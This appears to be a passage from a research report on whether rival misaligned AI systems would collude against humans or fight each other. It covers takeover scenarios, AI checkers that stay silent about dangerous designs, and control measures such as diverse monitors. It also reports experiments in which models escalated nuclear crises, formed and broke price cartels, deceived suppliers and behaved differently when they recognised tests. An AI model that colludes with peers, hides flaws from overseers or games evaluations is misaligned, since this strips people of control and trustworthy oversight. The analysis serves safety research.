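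Suppose AI system A checks the designs of another system, B, and people will reliably give A 5 units for reporting a dangerous one. The design has an 80% chance of giving B control of all 100 units, and B promises A half of them in return for silence. If A thinks B will keep its promise with probability $r$, staying silent is worth $0.8 \times 50 \times r = 40r$ units to A. A therefore stays silent if $r$ is above 12.5%, which requires little trust in B. If people raise the reward to 30 units, A stays silent only if $r$ is above 75%. If A can read B's code and be certain of the promise, people have to offer at least 40 units to get A to report the design.

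In *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest that if AI systems could not understand each other's minds as they are, they might redesign themselves so that others could see they were trustworthy. That would be a lot of work, but it would allow many deals that would otherwise be impossible. People could not join these deals, because they could not reliably tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

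Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, doubts that deals between AI systems that leave humans out will matter early on. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he expects the first powerful AI systems to be so messy that they will have to study each other as people do, mostly by watching behavior. If so, one system has no special way of checking another's promises, and people may be able to learn as much about a system as its rivals can.

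McCluskey also expects a delay. In *Cooperation with and between AGIs*, he points out that one AI system may be unable to tell whether another is really running the code it shows. He adds that evolution selected humans heavily for the ability to model each other, while developers will probably emphasize this skill less in AI systems. He therefore thinks systems at roughly human level are unlikely to cooperate this closely, but he can't say how long that will last or what people could do with the time.

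### Building a common successor

A and B could also hand everything to a new system that serves them both. Ruthenis suggests a successor whose goals are a weighted sum of theirs. If one system were stronger, it could insist on a larger weight for its own goals.

A weighted sum does not always produce a compromise. Suppose the successor has 100 units, and A's goal has a weight of 0.6 and B's a weight of 0.4. If $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the units it spends on each goal, and every unit is equally valuable, it maximizes $0.6x_A + 0.4x_B$. It does this by spending all 100 units on A's goal, which B would never accept. If each extra unit is worth less than the one before, the successor might instead maximize

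$$0.6\ln x_A + 0.4\ln x_B,$$

and it would then spend 60 units on A's goal and 40 on B's. Systems that valued every unit equally could simply tell the successor to carry out a fixed division.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, describes how two AI systems that do not trust each other could switch to a shared successor. Each side gradually replaces its own AI with the successor while the other side watches. If one side breaks the agreement when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight the 30% of its own machines that already run the successor, as well as all of the other side's machines. The arrangement offers little protection at the beginning, when the successor controls almost nothing.

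One ending of the scenario depends on a deal between rival AI systems. By early 2028, an American system called Agent-5 is far more capable than any human, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent-2, is somewhat less advanced. DeepCent-2 recognizes that Agent-5 is gathering power, since it would do the same in Agent-5's position. The two have different goals, but they agree to support each other against humans.

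The American and Chinese governments still think they are in an arms race. Agent-5 tells the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, and the Chinese AIs tell Beijing the same about the United States. Both countries build huge robot armies. In 2029, the AIs propose a peace treaty under which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, will replace them. People believe it will serve both countries, but its goals are a compromise between those of Agent-5 and DeepCent-2. In 2030, Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

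The people in this story gain nothing from having two rival AI systems. They can't see that the systems have settled with each other, and the apparent rivalry persuades them to hand over their weapons. Consensus-1 is what this report calls an exclusive settlement.

### Whether the deal in *AI 2027* would work

Gatlen, in *AI-2027 Response*, agrees that Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 would have reasons to make a deal but doubts that they could carry it out. DeepCent-2 would have trouble checking the work of a much more capable partner, and both would have to solve the alignment problem well enough to trust the successor. A system's goals may also be spread throughout its network, which would make them very hard to copy into another system. Gatlen guesses there is a 90% chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to do this with over 99% accuracy. During that time, people might become suspicious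 or somebody might build a stronger AI.

Gatlen proposes a lottery as a simpler alternative. Suppose that in a fight, Agent-5 has a 40% chance of winning, the Chinese system has a 10% chance, and otherwise both are destroyed. A lottery that gave Agent-5 an 80% chance of control and its rival a 20% chance would double each system's chance. By Fearon's reasoning, both would prefer a lottery to a fight as long as Agent-5's chance in the lottery was between 40% and 90%. But somebody would have to delete the loser, and no third party would be strong enough to ensure that this happened.

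These objections are most convincing when the systems are in a hurry. They also apply to any system that builds its own replacement, so if the objections are right, A and B may be slow to build stronger successors even without a deal. But the joint takeover calculation shows that A and B do not need a common successor if their chance of defeating humans is high enough.

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario by a related team, leads to a different settlement. Two misaligned systems, Agent-4 and Deep-2, join forces while neither can seize power alone. Each would betray the other if it became strong enough to win alone, but that never happens. A third system, Elara-3, is aligned with its American developers and has most of the world's computing power behind it.

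Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over and will soon fall behind, so they offer Elara-3 a deal. Humans would keep Earth and a quarter of space, and the misaligned systems would get the rest. The misaligned systems' share is larger than their strength would justify, but Elara-3 accepts to avoid deaths in a war and the risk of losing everything. The three systems design a successor to enforce the deal, and the deal holds.

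This settlement includes humans because a strong system represents them in the negotiations. A and B have no such partner. Both scenarios are fiction, and in the later one the writer chose to have the deal hold partly because that was easier to work out than a world war. The writer also tried an ending without a common successor, and another in which the successor enforced a treaty that protected the interests of many nations. Both alternatives ran into problems, but the writer did not know whether this was due to something about the world or a lack of imagination.

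### Negotiating faster than people can

Ruthenis considers all these technical methods plausible but unnecessary, because rival oligarchs manage to exploit the same population without reading each other's minds. Ruthenis argues that this is because powerful parties communicate with each other faster and more often than with the weak, so they have more chances to shape an agreement in their own favor.

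To illustrate this, Ruthenis imagines a member of a pre-industrial tribe whose land two hostile industrial nations want to colonize. The tribesman offers to lead one of them to valuable resources and help it trap the other, in return for protection. The offer is good, but he meets the colonizers only occasionally, while they talk to each other constantly about borders, trade and old disputes. The nation he approached hints at his offer to win a point in one of these arguments. Its rival becomes suspicious, and the trap loses much of its value. Eventually the rival makes a better offer than his, and the two nations divide the land.

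People can lose to a faster bidder even when they are willing to offer more. Suppose A's help is worth 40 units to people and 25 to B. With unlimited time to bid, people would win by offering slightly more than 25. But suppose they can make only one offer before A has to decide, while B can respond at once. They don't know B's limit and offer 15. B offers 16, and A accepts. People might do better by arranging for each side to submit a single sealed bid, or by making an offer that A must accept before it can speak to B. Both remedies work only if people control when A and B can communicate.

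A commenter on Ruthenis's post disputed its account of colonial history, arguing that colonial powers mostly fought one another and that local peoples took sides, with widely varying results. The commenter thought the Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock, and that their choice of colonial ally was probably part of the reason. Ruthenis asked how often colonized peoples had ended up better off by playing both sides, though the commenter had not claimed that they generally did.

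Colonial history gives some support to each view. European powers fought over colonies for centuries, so a shared interest in exploiting the weak does not guarantee a settlement. But they divided most of Africa with little fighting between them, and often abandoned their local allies when it suited them. Rivalry among the powers sometimes got a weaker people better terms for a while, but it rarely left them in control of their land.

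Law might give people a more secure place in the negotiations. An essay in Lawfare proposes giving AGIs basic private-law rights, especially the right to make contracts. Companies and states with conflicting aims use such rights to avoid violence, and AI systems and people might do the same. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that AIs could respect each other's property without respecting ours. Someone who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen doesn't conclude that the farmer is a thief. In the same way, one AI might see another take a human power plant and still trust it to keep their agreements. A pact might even exclude people without mentioning them, if it protected only those who could show their code to prove they had joined.

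### When informing stops paying

In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare playing AI systems off against each other to a few children trying to govern a city of sociopaths. The children use a treasure chest to reward any sociopath who reports a plot, but this stops working once the sociopaths can take the chest.

They expect the danger to be greatest when people are about to solve the alignment problem. Suppose A and B have a 20% chance of succeeding in a joint takeover. The attempt is worth an average of 10 units to each, so they prefer to keep the 20 units they already have. But if people are about to build an aligned superintelligence that will leave A and B with 5 units each, the same attempt becomes the better choice. People could prevent this by promising each of them 15 units afterwards, but A and B would have to believe the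 promise.

In the comparison with children, the governed are already far more capable than the governors, so it applies less to the period when people can still protect the chest. Yudkowsky and Soares think there could be several comparable AIs, but that a single dominant system is also quite possible, in which case people would have no rivalry to use.

### Making collusion a losing strategy

Drexler's reply to the collusion argument is about how people build and use AI systems. He first set it out in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and republished a slightly adapted version in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). He asks which conditions would make even a selfish superintelligence lose by colluding. The table also shows how A and B would compare after escaping.

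| Condition | Helps collusion | Hinders collusion | A and B after escaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many | Two |
| Effect of one defector | The plot can go on | The plot fails | The plot probably fails |
| Backgrounds and aims | Similar | Diverse or opposed | Different goals, perhaps similar training |
| Communication | Free | Limited to a few channels | Free |
| Decisions | Repeated, with visible actions | Made once, with little visible | Repeated, partly visible |
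| Knowledge of the situation | Shared | Missing or uneven | Mostly shared |

Adding more AI systems makes a plot more likely to be reported if the systems don't all make the same choice. Suppose several systems check an answer, a plot fails if any of them reports it, and each has a 10% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports the plot is 90% with one checker, 35% with ten and 4% with thirty. If all thirty are copies of one model and always make the same choice, the chance stays at 90%.

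Drexler argues that good engineering already favors these conditions. Developers who want reliable answers have reason to ask several different systems for proposals and have others look for mistakes. They can give each system only the information it needs and use fixed models that do not remember earlier tasks. One of Ruthenis's commenters imagined a system that receives a patient's data, recommends treatment for the next few minutes, forgets the case, and milliseconds later is assessing the structure of a building. The system would not know who was asking or whether anyone was watching, and it would have no spare computing time to negotiate with imagined copies of other systems.

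Christiano adds that such checks don't have to appeal to what a system wants. Developers can train a model until it finds serious flaws in other models' proposals. He accuses Yudkowsky of moving between two claims, that AI systems will want to cooperate and that training for adversarial tasks will fail to produce useful checks. Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on both. However, a checker that performs well in training might still stay silent about a serious flaw when it matters, if it can tell a real opportunity from a training exercise.

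McCluskey thinks Drexler is right in a narrow but very important sense, but worries that people will underestimate the risks. He does not think Drexler's precautions look prohibitively burdensome, but he doubts that a typical developer would adopt them without widespread concern about collusion. Developers also have reason to want systems that remember past work and communicate freely, because these abilities are useful in long projects.

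Drexler's argument does not show that A and B would remain rivals. Most of the conditions that helped people are gone once the two have escaped. Only the threat that a system will inform people still strongly deters a plot, and only while people can act on what they learn. Christiano also thinks humans would have very little chance of keeping control if extremely powerful misaligned systems were already running. His dispute with Yudkowsky is largely about what people can do before then.

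### A coalition around human interests

The commenter who disputed the colonial history also thought Ruthenis's assumption that every system was completely misaligned was unlikely. If some systems are partly aligned with people, their shared concern for humans gives them a natural basis for an alliance. The others, whose goals have little in common, might form an opposing alliance out of necessity. The commenter compared the two groups to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War.

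Partial alignment would make an alliance easier to hold together. Suppose C and D both care about people, but each also has a project of its own. If C betrayed D and took all 100 units, it would spend 40 on people and 60 on its project. D would still see 40 units spent on something it values, whereas A would get nothing if B betrayed it. D therefore needs much less proof of good faith to join C than A needs to join B.

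But the wartime comparison also supports the other side of the argument. The Soviet Union fought alongside the western Allies despite deep differences, and the alliance lasted until they had defeated Germany. A and B would need their alliance to last only until they had defeated the coalition and the people it protected.

The alliance between C and D also depends on both caring about the same thing. McCluskey imagines a huge number of AI systems that have each learned human values with some random mistakes. If the mistakes were unrelated and the systems had equal bargaining power, the mistakes would cancel out, and the systems would together want roughly what people want. He calls this wildly optimistic, since systems trained in similar ways would probably make similar mistakes.

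It is also uncertain which coalition would win. The AI Futures Project expects aligned systems to benefit from human support and from being able to tell the truth about themselves, but misaligned systems can break laws, harm people and act without permission. In the project's 2026 scenario, Agent-4, a misaligned system, gained weapons and allies this way despite having fewer resources.

### What follows if they settle by default

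The disagreement about settlement is a problem for both the conflict-reduction view and the rivalry view. Suppose there is a 95% chance that two rival AI systems will settle with each other and leave humans out, whatever anyone does. Then work to prevent war can change the outcome in at most 5% of cases, and humans can benefit from a lasting rivalry in at most the same 5%. If the chance of such a settlement is only 30%, war is a serious danger, but humans also have real leverage from the rivalry.

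Someone who holds the rivalry view can't dismiss the danger of war by saying that smart systems always find a deal, because rivalry would then be useless. People who want to reduce conflict also contradict themselves if they say both that rivalry is worthless because the systems will collude and that the systems are likely to fight unless people intervene.

Both could be right about different periods. If Christiano and McCluskey are correct about the delay, A and B might be unable to verify each other's promises for some years and then learn to. Suppose A and B would settle in 2032 without help, and the researcher's change to training lets them settle in 2030. This would prevent any war between them in those two years, but people would also lose two years to recruit informants or strengthen their defenses. So her work could matter a great deal even if A and B were certain to settle eventually.

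A late settlement isn't guaranteed either. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (2022), conflict could persist if, for example, AI systems lock in designs that can't solve problems of hidden information and commitment. A and B might do this early, while rushing to get ahead of each other, and then remain unable to make deals that later systems could make easily.

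It may also be easier to change the terms of a settlement than to change whether the systems settle. McCluskey thinks it very possible that people will have enough bargaining power to get some of their values into the goals that AI systems eventually share, but he doesn't find this reassuring because it is too hard to analyze. If he is right, a researcher who is sure that A and B will settle should work on including people in the deal while the two systems still need something from them.

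## How current AI systems behave as rivals

Researchers have put existing AI models, which are less powerful than A and B, into contests to see whether they fight, settle or cheat. The models nearly always escalated in simulated nuclear crises. In simulated markets, some agreed to overcharge customers and then broke the agreement.

### Threats and concessions in nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all of which now have stronger successors. Each pair played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

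Every turn, each leader predicted the other's next move and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Neither side saw the other's choice before making its own. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced an action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

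At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. At least one side threatened a strategic strike, which could destroy the other country, in 76% of them. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice escalated GPT-5.2's less extreme choices to all-out war.

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from a minimal one up to surrender, and no model ever chose one, however badly it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to its starting position, which made up about 7% of all choices. Payne suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in, or that they saw any concession as ruinous for their reputation. In one game, Claude recognized that both sides were in a dangerous spiral but escalated anyway, reasoning that if it backed down, rivals around the world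 would see that pressure worked, even though the game had only two players.

Threats rarely worked. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats or strikes, and they usually escalated instead. The few threats that succeeded came from players that had already shown they would follow through.

A threat that usually fails can still be worth making. In the earlier example, A threatened to kill a million people unless C handed over 10 units, and A would lose 2 units by carrying out the threat. If C gave in only 25% of the time, A would still gain 1 unit on average (25% of 10, minus 75% of 2), and the million people would die in three cases out of four. But if C's retaliation raised A's loss to 4 units, A would lose half a unit on average. The models' tendency to retaliate could therefore deter threats from a system that expected it, but in Payne's games retaliation mostly led to further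 escalation.

The models also behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. This table leaves out the games against copies when it counts wins.

| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened a strategic strike | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
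| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that its opponents began to ignore its warnings. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. In one, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12 and treated GPT-5.2's restraint as weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won. Payne thinks that training had given GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint that enough pressure could override, but cannot confirm this from outside OpenAI. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so time pressure may not explain the whole change.

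When Claude played a copy of itself, each side rated the other as highly credible, but they still reached the nuclear level by turn 4, and the game was over by turn 7. Better information about an opponent's resolve removes one of Fearon's causes of war only if there is also a deal that both sides prefer to fighting.

Payne's players probably had nothing to gain from a settlement. Every game produced a winner, and 86% ended in a knockout. Players who care only about winning gain nothing by settling, like the versions of A and B that valued only their lead over each other. But the rules of the game don't fully explain how the models behaved. In a scenario about defending an alliance, Claude and Gemini reached strategic threats and finished in 16 turns, while GPT-5.2 and its copy played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear posturing.

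The games support the worry that AI systems would harm people while fighting each other. Gemini once threatened to launch its missiles at the enemy's cities, though GPT-5.2 tried to limit its strikes to military targets. The games cannot test the rivalry view, because the people in them could not bargain with either side or take advantage of the conflict.

### A price agreement that lasted until the next price change

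Markets are closer to the situation of A, B and humans, because sellers can make deals with each other at their customers' expense. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, describes its simulation of a vending business in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). In the solo version, a model starts with \$500 and one vending machine and tries to earn as much as possible over a simulated year. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and compete with each other.

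In July 2026, the company reported on games between Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. The models could email each other under human names. They knew that their competitors were AI models, but not which model was behind which name. They could also send reports to their "management", which always replied that it had received the report and might or might not act on it, but never acted.

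All three models bought drinks for \$1.50 a bottle. According to the TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes, Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than \$2.15 and promised they would all sell out at a profit within a couple of days. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to \$2.14.

*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Opus's water sales then fell to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation, but said it would not report Sol to head office because undercutting was competition, not fraud. It then matched Sol's price of \$2.14. Sol, which had broken the agreement first, complained to management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus.

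To see who gained, suppose customers buy 90 bottles a day, always from the cheapest machine, and split their purchases evenly if prices are equal.

| Prices | Sol's daily profit | Opus's daily profit | Kimi's daily profit | Customers pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All charge \$2.15 | \$19.50 | \$19.50 | \$19.50 | \$193.50 |
| Only Sol charges \$2.14 | \$57.60 | \$0 | \$0 | \$192.60 |
| Sol and Opus charge \$2.14 | \$28.80 | \$28.80 | \$0 | \$192.60 |
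| All charge \$1.60 | \$3.00 | \$3.00 | \$3.00 | \$144.00 |

The agreement benefits all three sellers at the customers' expense. Sol's betrayal nearly triples its profit but saves the customers only 90 cents a day in total. Customers benefit substantially only if the sellers keep undercutting each other until the price is close to cost. Similarly, if B betrays A after an exclusive settlement and takes A's share, people get nothing back unless the two then have to compete for something that people still control.

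Betrayal was common in these games. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two, and Kimi K3 broke one. At one point Opus 5 recognized that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. It later proposed price floors anyway, or dividing the products among the competitors.

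According to TechFeed, Opus 5 also dropped an agreement with Kimi K3 and did not tell Kimi for a week, while both competitors undercut it. Breaking agreements does not seem to have held Opus 5 back, since Sizov calls it the best capitalist of all the models.

Opus 5 found another way to control prices. Without being asked, it set itself up as a wholesaler and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. A competitor that depends on Opus for supplies has less reason to cheat, since Opus can cut it off. A and B could stabilize a settlement in the same way if each made something the other needed.

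The emails to management are a small example of one AI system informing on another. Sol reported Opus for lowering a price, the only thing either had done that helped customers. Siding with Sol would have restored the cartel, though a manager who investigated the complaint might have discovered it. Opus had more reason to complain but stayed silent. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, found that models sometimes acted against their instructions to protect other models, even when nobody had offered them a deal.

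### How often models collude

A month before the games with Opus 5, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described five arena games between Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 started every price agreement. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 still finished behind both of them overall.

In one game, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing it as "market stabilization". It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so it could dictate the competitor's prices. Nobody had told it to form a cartel, but it found that cooperating with a rival was one way to pursue the goal it had been given.

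Because five games is a small sample, Andon Labs also compared the two Claude models in 24 runs of other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of its 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of its 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 had more opportunities to collude because it sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but its emails were also more than twice as likely to be about coordination.

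The newer models in the September games did not collude at all.

| Competitors | Arena games | Price agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | 5 | Fable 5 started all of them, and Opus 4.8 accepted invitations |
| Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 | 6 | Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in every game |
| Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 | 4 | None |

Andon Labs reports that Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. This is evidence against the idea that models become more willing to collude as they become more capable. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four September games without a cartel, and in the solo version it earned more than Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But all three September models deceived their suppliers, and Grok 4.7 also lied to its rivals, so the September models were not generally more honest.

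It is unclear why collusion stopped. Anthropic may have trained Opus 5.5 to avoid it, or the model may have worked out what the test measured. The other two competitors also changed, and they may not have invited Opus 5.5 to collude. Four games are also too few to show that collusion is rare. If these models colluded in 30% of games, there would still be a 24% chance of seeing no collusion in four games.

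### Collusion without an agreement

Sellers can keep prices high without discussing them. Each only has to learn that if it cuts its price, the others will follow. In *autonomous algorithmic collusion*, algorithms arrive at prices above the competitive level although nobody designed them to collude. Earlier studies mostly used simple learning programs. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that these programs were a limited threat in practice because they often needed long training and competitors might be able to exploit them. Language models avoid both obstacles because they can follow ordinary written instructions in many markets.

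Recent experiments have also found high prices when language models act as sellers. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested nine models in markets with two or three sellers and found that some kept prices higher than they would be if each seller chose its best price given the others' current prices.

Whether such prices last depends on how patient the sellers are. Suppose the cartel's total profit is 1 unit per day, and a seller's share of it is $s$. If the seller undercuts the others, it takes the whole unit for one day, and then a price war leaves everyone with no profit. With the discount factor $\delta$ from the zinc example, the seller keeps to the high price when

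$$\frac{s}{1-\delta} \geq 1, \quad \text{or} \quad s \geq 1-\delta.$$

A seller with a discount factor ($\delta$) of 0.8 needs at least 20% of the profit to stay in a cartel, so a cartel can include at most five such sellers. This is consistent with Drexler's view that collusion is easier among a few systems than among many.

Real markets would probably contain different models with different instructions. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) examines whether collusion survives such differences, using agents based on DeepSeek-R1. Patience is one of its central variables. In the simple model above, one impatient seller can end a cartel. If three sellers split the profit evenly and one has a $\delta$ of 0.5, that seller will undercut the others, because it needs half the profit to keep colluding and gets only a third.

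But the others could pay the impatient seller to stay. If their own $\delta$ is 0.9, they need only 10% each, so they can give that seller half and still have more than they need. They would have to agree on this division, though, which may be harder without talking. For the same reason, differences between A and B might delay a settlement without preventing it.

Drexler lists limited communication among the conditions that hinder collusion, but these studies suggest that sellers that interact every day and can see each other's prices may not need any other way to communicate. People who supervise several AI systems would therefore have to limit both what each system can observe about the others' actions and what messages it can send. That may be impractical if the systems have to work in the same market or on the same project.

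### Whether powerful misaligned systems would behave like this

Payne's models were playing characters. The instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, and Gemini then wrote that its unpredictability was a useful tool. In one scenario, the model playing a rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again, so unsurprisingly the models reasoned about attacking before the balance shifted. Their reasoning fits Fearon's account of preventive war, but they could have repeated it from their instructions or from the many books about the Cold War in their training data.

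The vending machine games also pushed the models toward ruthless behavior. *Andon Labs*, an entry in a digest of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, quotes instructions for an arena game that threatened to shut down agents that did not earn enough. A model might act differently as an ordinary shop assistant. TechFeed notes that Anthropic had reported an unusually low rate of deception for Opus 5 five days before the arena results appeared. Both findings can be correct because Anthropic used different tests. A and B would also face strong competitive pressure, so an experiment with such pressure may be closer to their situation than one without it.

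Models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, which can make their behavior worse or better. Fable 5 once considered not paying a refund because the customers were only part of the simulation. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, seems to have become suspicious instead. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that during the solo vending test, the model recalled details of the paper that introduced the benchmark. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as a test question. It placed only small orders and finished twelfth.

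In another experiment, peralice (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying the task was part of a benchmark. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate fell from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls these results very tentative. If they hold up, good behavior in a test the model can recognize is weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

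Opus 5.5 may have refused to join cartels only because it knew it was in a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites evidence against this explanation. Anthropic examined its models' internal workings during safety audits and found that awareness of a test had influenced a real choice in 36% of transcripts for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. These audits were not market simulations, but such a small difference is unlikely to explain why Opus 5 colluded in every game and Opus 5.5 in none.

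These models differed most from A and B in having no lasting goals of their own in the experiments. Opus 5 pursued profits because its instructions were to make money, and it would have tried to save money if a customer had hired it. When a game ended, neither model had anything left to protect. A and B would keep the same goals for years, which would make them more patient and could make a settlement between them last longer, but would also give them more reason to fight over a permanent advantage.

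The models also could not make binding promises or inspect each other's code, so their broken truces are most relevant to the early period Christiano describes, when AI systems can judge each other only by their behavior. During that period, A and B might agree to exclude people and then cheat each other repeatedly. Learning to verify promises later could prevent such cheating. With a binding promise, Sol could not have sold at \$2.14 after committing to \$2.15, and the customers would have kept paying the higher price.

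Neither kind of experiment gave people an active part. The customers could not organize a boycott, and management ignored every complaint. A better test of the rivalry view would let management investigate complaints, reward the accurate ones and punish false ones. Researchers could then compare prices with and without the reward and see whether a model like Opus would still keep quiet about Sol.

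## Adding up the gains and losses at each stage of human control

The researcher's change to training would make war between A and B less likely, but it might also make them more willing to act together against people. She can't learn from experiments on current models how large these effects would be. She can still work out how large they would have to be before the change did more harm than good.

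### The calculation

Let $C$ be the fall in the probability of destructive conflict, and $L_C$ the loss to humans if such a conflict happens. Let $T$ be the rise in the probability of a joint takeover, and $L_T$ the extra loss to humans if that happens. Then

$$\text{net effect} = C \times L_C - T \times L_T.$$

A positive result means the change helps people. A loss of 0 means A and B neither fight nor take over, and a loss of 1 means human extinction. If the two systems take over together and fight later, that counts as a joint takeover. The figures below are invented.

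| | Without the change | With the change | With the change, if takeover rises more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive conflict (loss 0.6) | 20% | 12% | 12% |
| Joint takeover (loss 0.9) | 10% | 14% | 16% |
| Neither (loss 0) | 70% | 74% | 72% |
| Average loss | 0.210 | 0.198 | 0.216 |

In the middle column, conflict falls by 8 percentage points, a gain of 0.048 (0.08 × 0.6). Joint takeover rises by 4 points, a loss of 0.036 (0.04 × 0.9). The net gain is 0.012. If a loss of 1 stands for 8 billion deaths, this is equivalent to saving 96 million lives. But if joint takeover rises by 6 points, to 16%, the loss is 0.054 and the change does slightly more harm than good. The gain and loss are equal when joint takeover rises by about 5.3 points (0.048 ÷ 0.9).

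The starting probabilities of 20% and 10% don't affect the result. The change helps as long as $T/C$ is less than $L_C/L_T$, which is two thirds here. The researcher would therefore do harm if she added more than two joint takeovers for every three wars she prevented.

A change that makes A and B more cooperative could also lead to joint takeovers in the 70% of cases where they would have neither fought nor taken over together. If one in twelve of these cases became a joint takeover, that alone would add 5.8 percentage points to the chance of one. The change would then do harm even if every war it prevented ended in an inclusive settlement.

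The formula also leaves out a smaller loss. A and B might get along better without taking over, and people would then get worse terms from both. If people lost 0.02 in every case with neither war nor takeover (74% of cases), the overall loss would be about 0.015, enough to cancel the gain of 0.012.

### Three stages of human control

The researcher would make her change once, while people are still training A and B, but much of its effect could come later. The next table gives invented figures for three stages, and each row assumes events have reached that stage.

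| Stage | Gain from less conflict | Cost of more joint takeover | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans in control | 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 | 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 | −0.007 |
| Control contested | 0.08 × 0.6 = 0.048 | 0.04 × 0.9 = 0.036 | +0.012 |
| Control lost | 0.08 × 0.3 = 0.024 | 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.004 | +0.020 |

While humans are in control, they can shut A and B down or retrain them. A fight between the two might ruin a project or damage a company's computers, but people could stop it before it spread, so preventing it would bring little benefit. Joint takeover is unlikely at this stage, but people would lose almost everything if it happened. People also rely partly on AI systems to check each other's work, and a system that has learned to cooperate with its peers may be less willing to report them. A rise of one percentage point in the chance of takeover would outweigh the benefit of preventing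 fights.

Once control is contested, neither people nor the AI systems can simply impose their will, and reducing conflict among the systems brings both large gains and large losses. People live among the power plants and data centers that the systems would fight over, so fighting would endanger them. Redwood Research expects less powerful AI systems to kill a larger share of the population during a takeover, because they would find it harder to be sure of winning without doing so. However, a system that still needs human allies has a reason to kill fewer people. People also have the most to lose from a joint takeover at this stage, because they still hold much of what the systems want, and rivalry may be keeping the systems from taking it. Because the gains and losses are both large, a modest error in estimating either can change whether reducing conflict is good for people overall.

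The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario reaches its climax at this stage. The two misaligned systems have a 10% chance of taking over, and much of that chance depends on turning people against each other. After an Iranian drone swarm hits an American company's data center in the United Arab Emirates, the United States retaliates but does not escalate. The two systems then decide that a world war is unlikely and offer a deal instead of attempting a takeover. For the first few months, enforcing the deal means shutting down about 90% of the world's AI computing power. If the deal failed, the systems would try to take over.

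In this story, humans give up three quarters of space for peace. If refusing the deal had given them a 90% chance of keeping all of it, they would have kept 90% on average instead of 25%. Someone who cared only about humanity's long-term resources might have refused, while someone who cared mainly about the people a war would kill might have accepted. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped shape the scenario, found its ending a bit too optimistic. He thought the United States might instead have kept racing and won everything, or a third world war might have broken out.

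By the time control is lost, A and B can run their own mines, factories and power plants. People have nothing left to sell or withhold, and they can't act on a warning from either system. Little stops A and B from dividing the world between them, so in the table the researcher's change is assumed to make this 20 points more likely. But the division does people very little extra harm, because they were already powerless.

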